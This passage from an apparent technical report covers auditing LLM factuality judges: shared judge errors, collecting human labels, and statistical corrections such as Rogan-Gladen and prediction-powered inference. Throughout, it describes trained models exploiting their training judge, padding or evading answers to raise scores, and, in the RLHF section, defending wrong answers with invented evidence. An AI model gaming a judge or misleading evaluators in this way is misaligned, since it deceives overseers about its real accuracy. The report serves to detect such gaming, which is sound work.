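*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own. Its similarity measure, CAPA, corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but it sets the expected agreement at the level two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

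Nine judges then graded answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because better models also resemble good judges more, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version (41% versus 51%). Goel and colleagues conclude that choosing a held-out judge is not enough, because the judge may still resemble the model it scores. The effect may be smaller for factuality judges that search, since a judge with good evidence has less need to rely on its own knowledge.

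Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel loses when its members share errors. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. Their main panel combined five small open models with two prompts each. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

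The judges chose the better of two responses, so these numbers may not carry over to checking single claims. Still, a panel of three leading models from three companies closely resembles the one that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Frontier models and small open models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07). Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three leading models (93.3%), because the small models made more errors.

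Because of this correlation, the 1,000 votes from ten judges scoring 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 factuality prompts, counting every vote separately made a difference look statistically significant in 22% of samples where a test based on whole prompts did not. It is safer to average the panel's verdicts for each prompt first, then calculate the uncertainty across prompts.

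Another example is Gehrmann's experiment with summaries, in which judges matched human labels 70% to 74% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries. If each were right 72% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on only about 60% (0.72² + 0.28²). The higher agreement could mean that the models made the same errors or that the human labels were wrong where both models were right, but agreement between judges can't show which.

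Even changing the type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Possible causes include overly literal reading, conventions that the rubric leaves unstated and disagreement among the human raters, but the data were insufficient to tell these causes apart.

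### How shared errors hide the gap

In the earlier example, training raised the training judge's score from 0.62 to 0.80 but left true precision at 0.60. Out of 1,000 claims, 400 are false. The judge accepts 80 of these before training and 260 afterwards.

Suppose a panel accepts 90% of true claims, as the training judge does. It also accepts 80% of the false claims that the training judge accepts, but only 5% of those the training judge rejects. Before training, the panel accepts 0.80 × 80 + 0.05 × 320 = 80 false claims, so its score is also 0.62. After training, it accepts 0.80 × 260 + 0.05 × 140 = 215, and its score is 0.755. The panel's score rises by 0.135 although the model is no more truthful. The proxy-reference gap appears to have grown by 0.045, but it has actually grown by 0.18.

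The result depends on how many errors the panel shares:

| False claims the panel accepts, if the training judge accepts them | If the training judge rejects them | Panel's score before | Panel's score after | Growth in gap detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 5% | 0.62 | 0.755 | 0.045 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0 |

Before training, all four panels have the same TPR and FPR, so they would agree with human labels equally often and ordinary validation couldn't tell them apart. To distinguish them, a developer would have to take claims that humans labeled false but the training judge accepts, and count how many of them each panel also accepts.

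This makes the check better at detecting that a model has exploited the training judge than at ruling it out. If the panel's gain is far smaller than the training judge's, and noise can't explain the difference, the model has probably exploited the training judge. If the gains are similar, the model may have improved, or the panel may share the training judge's errors.

### What else should differ

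Judges from other model families can still repeat errors caused by the training judge's claim extractor, evidence source, prompt or definition of what to count if they use the same ones.

Suppose a trained model writes that Ada Lovelace studied mathematics at Cambridge under Augustus De Morgan. De Morgan did teach her, but privately. If the extractor produces only the claim that she studied mathematics under De Morgan, every judge on the panel will correctly accept it, and none of them will check the part about Cambridge. Shared evidence can cause a similar problem, because if a search returns a web page that wrongly puts Lovelace at Cambridge, three judges reading that page may all accept the Cambridge claim. A panel that extracts its own claims and runs its own searches has a chance of catching both errors.

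The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompt templates on 402 responses with human labels, about 13% of which were inaccurate. GPT-4o accepted 18% of the inaccurate responses with the strictest template and 98% with the most lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate ranged from 21% to 89%. With the strictest template, GPT-4o also rejected 39% of the accurate responses. If a whole panel uses the training judge's prompt and that prompt is lenient, every judge on the panel could accept too many inaccurate responses.

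Finally, the panel should answer a different question, such as which response is more useful, as it did when Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric. Otherwise it can't detect a definition gap.

A developer who changes everything at once and finds a shortfall won't know what caused it. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the prompts, rubrics and instructions the same in their first comparison so that any difference would come from the judge model. A developer can do the same and then run a second comparison with a separate extractor, evidence source and prompt. A shortfall that appears only in the second comparison points to one of those parts.

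### Benchmarks with several judges

FACTS Grounding, from researchers at Google, is the best-known factuality benchmark that uses a panel of judges. It tests whether long answers stay faithful to a document supplied with the prompt. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support, and the score is the average over three judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The judges also disqualify evasive answers, but only if all three agree. An example of an evasive answer is a summary of a wind energy report that says only that wind energy is clean but has "some challenges". Disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

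*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the panel with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, selected using 320 responses with human ratings. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about half of the inaccurate responses and GPT-5 about a third. That was an improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the original panel, which accepted 85% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human ratings more often than either new judge (81%, against 76% and 72%), but it did so by accepting nearly every response.

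Panels don't always outperform a single judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a majority vote of three judges was often more accurate than the individual judges, but OpenAI's o3-mini alone did better on one set of questions. For short questions with known answers, Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked models in the same order as a panel of judges from three companies, so they kept the single judge for simplicity. The choice of judge matters less when there is a reference answer, because the judge has less to decide.

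A benchmark's judge is no longer held out once developers train against it or a close copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the FACTS Grounding method as a reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Their prompt for the training judge closely follows a published FACTS template, down to its example about apples and bananas. The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the model's answers to new prompts in the final test on FACTS Grounding. FACTS keeps half of its prompts private, which prevents developers from training on those prompts but not from training against the published method.

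The researchers trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. They used other judges elsewhere: on LongFact, a set of open-ended factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims with a search engine. The scores are the percentage of responses in which the judge accepts every claim:

| Model | FACTS Grounding (training judge) | Claims per response | LongFact (held-out judge) | Claims per response |
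|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 35.0 → 79.4 | 14.2 → 5.4 | 32.0 → 51.5 | 23.3 → 15.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.1 → 79.4 | 8.5 → 4.2 | 38.0 → 73.0 | 22.6 → 14.7 |

The gains were also large under the held-out judge, so the improvement was probably not just exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B. But the two benchmarks use different prompts and evidence, so the difference between their gains doesn't measure the proxy-reference gap. This score is also easier to raise with shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 94% chance of being right, a response with five claims is entirely correct 73% of the time, and one with fourteen claims only 42%. Wang and colleagues observed the models learning to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers, and their attempts to prevent this either failed to make the answers longer or reduced accuracy.

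Scoring the same FACTS Grounding responses, from before and after training, with the benchmark's official judges would provide the missing comparison and take few resources. Even those judges would not be entirely independent of the training judge, since GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI. Gehrmann wants researchers on metrics and reward models to share their methods, but advises against using a metric as a reward model or a reward model as a metric, because a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

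## Collecting new human labels on the trained model's outputs

Human labels can help reveal errors that held-out judges share with the training judge, but only if people label the trained model's outputs. Human labelers also make mistakes.

### Why old labels are not enough

A developer usually still has the human labels used to validate the judge before training. Those labels remain correct, but the trained model writes different claims. In the earlier example of false dates and job titles, labels on the base model's claims would give a false-positive rate of 0.20 for the judge, although training had raised it to 0.65. Collecting more labels on the base model's claims would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

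A developer who had noticed the difference between dates and job titles could reweight the old labels to match the new mix. Reweighting works only for kinds of error that appear in the old sample, and training can make an error common even if it was too rare to appear there before.

The base model's outputs need fresh labels too, because annotators' accuracy can change over time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual workers matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool was more experienced. If a developer compared last year's labels on the base model with this year's labels on the trained model, a shift like that could be mistaken for an effect of training the model.

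### How to collect the labels

The developer gives both models the same new prompts and samples claims from both sets of responses. Taking one claim per response is sensible because ten claims from a biography of the wrong person would all share one mistake. The developer can oversample important kinds of claims, such as those the judge accepted, if they record each claim's probability of being sampled.

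**Blinding.** Annotators should see the claims in random order, without the model's name or the judge's verdict. Someone who knows which model is supposed to be better may judge its claims more leniently. Annotators can still recognize a model by its style, especially if training has made its answers much longer or shorter.

Showing labellers the judge's verdict is riskier still. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared people's labels with GPT-4o's on whether a passage supported a sentence. People who labelled from scratch agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time, while those who edited its labels agreed with it 72% of the time. The study found that people sometimes read carelessly, and GPT-4o's labels may have corrected some of those errors, but they may also have swayed people's judgement. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these effects, so an audit of a judge should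 hide its verdicts from the labellers.

Everyone who labels a claim should see the same evidence and the sentence the claim came from. Labels based on the judge's own search results test whether the judge read those results correctly. If annotators search for themselves, their labels also help identify claims that the judge accepted because of an unreliable page. The developer needs to record these two kinds of label separately. The date of the response also matters, because a claim about who holds an office may have been true when the model wrote it.

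Without a "cannot tell" option, annotators have to guess or follow a rule that hides their doubt. *NewsBench* had its experts mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true if the matter was ambiguous, so a doubtful claim counted in the model's favor. Under VeriScore's rule, the same claim would count against the model. With a third label, the developer can calculate the score both ways.

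**Relevance.** Annotators should also say whether the claim, assuming it is true, gives information that the prompt asked for. This label detects padding.

Labels on single claims can't show what a response left out. Amatya and colleagues first reproduced Chen and colleagues' method without the relevance part of the reward. When they asked the model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it might not have any information about him, explained what garden designers do, named three famous ones and apologized. The response scored 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the factuality part of the reward. An annotator checking each claim separately would probably confirm nearly all of them. Relevance labels would identify the padding, but someone has to read the whole response to see that the model declined to answer.

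Another tested method, FAITH, reduced the average biography from 274 words to 3. A separate group of annotators should therefore read complete responses from both models and note whether each response answers the question, whether it declines, and which important facts it leaves out.

### An audit of 300 claims

Amatya and colleagues followed much of this procedure for claims. They had trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with five published methods, which gave them six variants including the untrained one. They took 50 claims from each variant, at most one per response. Of the 300 claims, 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to other factual questions. They spread the sample evenly over the four combinations of VeriScore's verdict (supported or unsupported) and another automatic label (relevant or irrelevant).

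Two of the paper's authors then labelled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They saw the prompt, the claim, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results. For biographies they also saw up to ten passages from Wikipedia, which they judged separately. They labelled a claim "supported" only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names and dates. They labelled it "not supported" if the evidence contradicted any part, and "cannot tell" otherwise. They could not use their own knowledge.

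Both annotators decided that 24 of the 300 were not claims. VeriScore's extractor sometimes picks out fragments. Elsewhere in the data, it had listed a singer's song titles as separate claims and marked them supported.

Both annotators gave a usable web-evidence label to 261 claims. Counting "cannot tell" as unsupported, they agreed on 203, or 78%, with a kappa of 0.50. VeriScore matched 84% of these 203 shared labels, with a kappa of 0.65. The 203 exclude every claim on which the annotators differed, and those are probably the hardest, so the higher figure doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person. It agreed with one annotator 80% of the time and with the other 75%, about as often as they agreed with each other.

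VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. Together with the 84%, these figures imply roughly the following counts:

| VeriScore's verdict | People: supported | People: unsupported | VeriScore correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (about 122) | 118 | 4 | 97% |
| Rejected (about 81) | 28 | 53 | 65% |

Most of VeriScore's errors were wrong rejections. It accepted only 4 of the 57 unsupported claims, a false-positive rate of about 7%, so its scores are more likely to understate precision than to inflate it. This supports using VeriScore for measurement, but it is weaker evidence for using it as a training judge, because only one of the six variants had been trained against it, and that run was about a tenth of the published length.

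### Reweighting a balanced sample

Balancing the sample gave Amatya and colleagues enough claims of each kind, but it also made the sample unlike ordinary text. People labelled 146 of the 203 claims as supported, or 72%, and that figure describes no model's actual output. VeriScore accepted about 43% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies and 68% in its answers to other questions. If it is right about 97% of acceptances and 65% of rejections in both, the share of claims that people would call supported is:

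biographies: 0.43 × 0.97 + 0.57 × 0.35 ≈ 0.62

other questions: 0.68 × 0.97 + 0.32 × 0.35 ≈ 0.77

The agreement rate changes as well. The 84% becomes about 79% for biographies and 87% for the other questions.

Even these figures are rough, partly because the sample also weighted relevant and irrelevant claims equally, although about nine in ten of the supported claims in the untrained model's biographies were relevant. A proper correction would need VeriScore's accuracy for each of the four combinations of verdict and relevance. The 65% is also the less certain of the two rates. If about 150 of the sampled claims had each verdict, the shared labels cover about four fifths of the accepted claims but only just over half of the rejected ones. The rest dropped out because the annotators disagreed or gave no usable label.

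Fifty claims per variant are too few to show whether training changed the judge's errors. After the same losses, each variant has about 34 claims left, of which VeriScore accepted about 20. If one method had raised the share of wrong acceptances from 3% to 10%, a sample of 20 would still contain at most one wrong acceptance 39% of the time, and one or none is also the likely result at 3%. The audit can rule out a judge that is badly wrong overall, but checking a gain requires separate error rates for the judge on the base model's outputs and on the trained model's.

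The relevance labels also needed checking. Where the two people agreed with each other, they upheld the automatic filter's decision on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Scores that leave out "irrelevant" claims are therefore too low, and a developer who used them to measure padding would overestimate it.

### When the human label is wrong

Human labelers can agree and still be wrong. The experts in *NewsBench* disagreed often enough that senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge marked false and the experts marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

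Reference answers from leading specialists also contain errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, grading their answers against solutions from the physicists who contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems, but when the researchers consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems. Astra's answers agreed with the corrected solutions in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

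*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. It audited a grader's rejections of a model's answers to 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts. It attributed 86 of the rejections to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model.

All three reviews covered answers that a grader had marked wrong, so their corrections could hardly lower a model's score. A false claim that both the judge and the annotators accept never comes up for review. Such errors are the most worrying kind after training against a judge, because the judge has been rewarding them. A developer should therefore include some of the claims that both accepted in the second review, along with the disputed ones.

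Planted errors are another way to check annotators. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hired PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. In four out of five of these, the researchers had altered a genuine sentence to introduce a realistic error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause or a missing qualification. The specialists got 60.8% of the tests right, although they knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Auditors can use the same method to estimate how often their own annotators accept false claims.

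### Answers that convince people

Training can also make false answers harder for people to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human judgments. Their models either answered questions about a long story and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could measure the people's own false-positive rate on problems that both versions of the model got wrong:

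| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | People's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. On the story questions, they had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. If this happened in a factuality audit, human ratings would rise along with the judge's scores, so the proxy-reference gap would stay small.

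Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of this result to the training setup. The code for the story task cut each story so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given any of the story, so they could favor only arguments that sounded right. The model therefore could not learn which answers were right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

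They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they withheld the full story again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the story made most of the difference. Wen and colleagues say they limited the information deliberately and that doing so was realistic, since human evaluators can't read everything either. Their critics point out that the paper never mentions this limit.

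The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so the original human measurements are still valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The reward used to train those models could not check the facts. A factuality judge that works from memory has a similar limitation, but one that retrieves good evidence does not.

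Annotators who label single claims are somewhat less likely to be misled, because they see the evidence and little of the surrounding argument. Planted errors can't measure the remaining risk, because the researchers, not the trained model, write them. To measure it, a specialist with no time limit has to verify some of each model's own claims. The developer can then count how many of the false claims ordinary annotators accept.

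### Who should label, and what it costs

For everyday facts, several crowd workers are better than one, but a good AI system may be more accurate than either. Jain and colleagues compared five ways of labelling their 1,918 sentences, using labels from more careful human raters as the reference:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 75.1% |
| Majority of about five workers | 80.6% |
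| AI system with a search engine | 87.7% |
| AI system, with the workers' majority where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers seeing the AI system's evidence | 91.3% |

The workers' majority was right more often than the AI system (71.3% vs. 60.5%) on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident.

Seeing search results and quotations raised individual workers' accuracy on these sentences from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI system's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Workers who also saw the system's reasoning and verdicts improved more when the verdicts were right, but did worse than unaided workers when the verdicts were wrong. By the later round, the more practiced workers no longer benefited from the evidence, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

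The most accurate method in the table is unsuitable for auditing a training judge if that judge also serves as the method's AI system. People would check only the 15% of sentences on which the judge had low confidence. Any false claim it accepted with high confidence would enter the reference labels unchecked, and training may have made such claims common. An audit has to sample claims at every level of confidence, and any evidence shown to annotators should come from a separate search.

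Specialists are necessary when a claim takes expertise to understand, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that specialists work better as reviewers than as first labellers. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds in which they assessed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI systems. Specialists can also rely too much on the AI system, so the hidden tests should include claims that it gets wrong.

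The cost of new labels depends mostly on how long a claim takes to check. Jain and colleagues' workers rated about 25 sentences an hour in the first round, and about 14 an hour in later experiments with harder sentences. Two labels on each of 300 claims would take about 24 hours at the first rate and 42 at the second. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. At those rates, the 600 labels would cost between $900 and $1,800. Technical claims can take much longer to check. Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim in a research report can take hours. At two hours each, 600 labels would take 1,200 hours of specialists' time.

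## Estimating the true gain from a few human labels

A judge can score thousands of claims cheaply, while people can usually check only a few hundred. The judge's average is precise but may be biased, whereas the human average is imprecise but has little bias if the annotators are careful. Standard statistical methods can combine the two estimates.

The judge's bias is its score minus the model's true precision, in other words the proxy-reference gap with a perfect reference. Rearranging the earlier formula for the growth in that gap gives

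true gain = judged gain − (judge bias after training − judge bias before training)

A constant bias cancels, so what matters is whether the bias moved.

The judge's bias can change even if the model has not exploited the judge. A judge with constant error rates understates a real improvement, so its bias falls as the model becomes more truthful.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores 2,000 claims from each model, and the score rises from 0.62 to 0.80. People then label another 300 randomly chosen claims from each model, and the judge scores these too. For now, assume the human labels are correct and the claims are independent.

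| Judge's verdict | Human label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Supported | 159 | 195 |
| Accepted | Unsupported | 27 | 45 |
| Rejected | Supported | 21 | 15 |
| Rejected | Unsupported | 93 | 45 |

Before training, the judge wrongly accepts 27 of 300 claims and wrongly rejects 21. Its labels differ from the human labels on 48 claims (16%), but most of these errors offset each other, leaving a bias of 6/300, or +0.02. After training, the judge wrongly accepts 45 claims and wrongly rejects only 15. Its labels now differ on 60 claims (20%), and the bias is 30/300, or +0.10. The true gain is the measured gain minus the change in bias, or 0.18 − (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.10.

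Almost half of the judged gain is false, but a developer who looked only at agreement would see only a small drop, from 84% to 80%.

### Inverting the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that is sometimes wrong. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave a correction. Applied to a judge, it solves the measured-precision identity for the true precision:

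true precision = (judge's score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the judge's TPR before training is 159/180 = 0.883 and its FPR is 27/120 = 0.225, so the corrected precision is (0.62 − 0.225)/(0.883 − 0.225) = 0.60. After training, the TPR is 0.929, the FPR is 0.50, and the corrected precision is 0.70. The gain is again 0.10.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model judges, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in the two rates. They point out that the correction stays valid when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled data and the new data, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Measuring the rates once and reusing them for later models relies on that assumption, which they justify by noting that evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt.

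Training against a judge can change its error rates even when the judge and prompt stay the same. If the developer in the example applied the old rates to the trained model, the corrected precision would be (0.80 − 0.225)/0.658 = 0.87 and the gain would be 0.27, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected gain of 0.18. With fixed rates, the method takes the whole judged gain, including the part that came from exploiting the judge, and divides it by TPR − FPR.

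Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reuse can go badly wrong even when nobody has trained a model against the judge. Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. In biology, both judges accepted about 98% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's.

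| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 and −11.5 | −4.6 and −3.8 |
| Both models corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 and −21.8 | −8.9 and −5.7 |

Each pair of figures gives the results for the two judges. All four estimates with reused rates had 95% intervals entirely below zero, so they were statistically significant in the wrong direction. In mathematics, first testing whether the models differed in TPR − FPR would not have prevented this, because the difference was not statistically significant for either judge. Fiedler recommends reporting that difference with its interval, but treats an interval that includes zero as necessary, not sufficient, for sharing rates.

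Epidemiologists give similar advice. When comparing two groups, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to each group separately unless there is reason to assume that both have the same error rates (*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). For a factuality judge, the two groups are the base model and the trained model.

### Prediction-powered inference

The second method estimates the bias directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average prediction on a large unlabelled sample and subtract the average error on a small labelled one:

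corrected score = mean judge score on the N judged claims − mean of (judge − human) on the n labelled claims

A supported claim counts as 1 and an unsupported claim as 0. The corrected scores in the example are 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60 and 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The method assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy, but the labelled claims must represent the model's output, so oversampled claims need correspondingly smaller weights. The labels also must not have been used to build the judge. A developer who uses the 300 labels to improve the judge's prompt needs fresh labels for the correction.

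The uncertainty comes from both samples:

variance ≈ var(judge)/N + var(judge − human)/n

For yes-or-no verdicts, var(judge) is the score times one minus the score, and var(judge − human) is the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias.

| | var(judge)/2,000 | var(judge − human)/300 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2356/2,000 = 0.000118 | 0.1596/300 = 0.000532 | 0.000650 |
| After training | 0.1600/2,000 = 0.000080 | 0.1900/300 = 0.000633 | 0.000713 |

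The total, 0.001363, is the variance of the gain. The standard error is its square root, 0.037, and 1.96 standard errors is 0.072, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17.

This is hardly better than ignoring the judge, since the 300 human labels alone give the same estimate with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18. The judge helps only to the extent that the difference judge − human varies less than the human labels do. Training against the judge has made it less useful for measuring the result, because those variances are 0.16 and 0.24 on the base model's claims but 0.19 and 0.21 on the trained model's.

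A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

corrected score = mean human label + λ × (mean judge score on the judged claims − mean judge score on the labelled claims)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best values in the example are about 0.58 before training and 0.49 after. The table compares the methods, with the last column showing how many human labels per model would give the same precision without a judge:

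| Method | 95% interval for the gain | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with rates measured on each model | −0.02 to 0.22 | 115 |
| Human labels alone | 0.02 to 0.18 | 300 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.03 to 0.17 | 330 |
| PPI++ | 0.04 to 0.16 | 430 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds generally for the three judge-based methods in large samples. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using only a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original method and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. Intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true win rate for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

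Rogan-Gladen can improve on human labels alone, but only with a good judge. According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time, and more often when the true score is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

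*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that correction methods can at best halve the number of human labels needed when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates. A few dozen labels are therefore unlikely to be enough for a developer whose training judge is about as capable as the trained model.

### Claims from the same response

So far the example has treated the 300 labelled claims as independent, but claims from one response tend to be right or wrong together. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the variance:

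design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of labelled claims per response and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same response. With five claims from each of 60 responses and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 300 labels give about as much information as 167 independent ones. If the same factor applies to the judged claims, the interval widens by a factor of √1.8, or about 1.34, and runs from about 0.00 to 0.20, which is barely enough to show that the model improved.

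Such effects can be much larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, a design effect of about nine.

Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that PPI++ intervals can miss the true value far too often when the method ignores grouping. They estimated how often Japan's prime minister appeared in television news, using a face-recognition system in place of a judge and video frames in place of claims. Because frames from the same broadcast were highly correlated, the 95% intervals contained the true share only 25% to 54% of the time. Their version of PPI++, which calculates the variance across whole broadcasts, raised this to between 93% and 95% in all but one setting.

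They also found that spreading scarce labels out works better. With 5% of frames labelled, labelling entire broadcasts nearly doubled the error compared with choosing frames across all of them. In the factuality example, labelling one randomly chosen claim from each of 300 responses would narrow the interval from 0.00–0.20 to about 0.02–0.18, provided the responses are of similar length. If lengths vary, this method estimates the average precision per response. To estimate the precision of all claims pooled, the developer has to weight each label by the number of claims in its response.

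A bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval that accounts for claims being grouped within responses. The developer draws whole responses at random with replacement, keeps all the claims and labels in each, and recalculates the corrected gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If both models answered the same prompts, it is better to draw prompts and keep the two responses to each prompt together. Some prompts are hard for both models, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes part of the variation this causes, as Miller explains.

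None of this works well with very few responses. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that both the bootstrap and the standard formulas for grouped data understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the intervals above rely on that approximation. Sixty responses are well below that number, even if they contain 300 claims.

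### How many labels to collect

More judge scores help little once there are a few thousand. In the example with independent claims, raising the number of judged claims per model from 2,000 to 20,000 narrows the interval only from ±0.072 to ±0.067. Doubling the human labels to 600 per model instead narrows it to ±0.055. An interval of ±0.05 would require about 540 human labels per model even with unlimited judge scores, or about 970 with a design effect of 1.8.

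This calculation is worth doing before paying for labels. If the true gain is 0.10, a study with 300 labels per model has a 77% chance of producing an interval entirely above zero when claims are independent, but about a 52% chance when the design effect is 1.8. A small pilot on both models can estimate the disagreement rates and the correlation within responses. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning sample sizes.

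The developer should split the labels about equally between the two models. If the developer used all 600 on the trained model and relied on old validation results for the base model, a 5-point error in the old bias estimate would shift the estimated gain by 5 points, and the interval would not reflect that error.

### Errors that no correction removes

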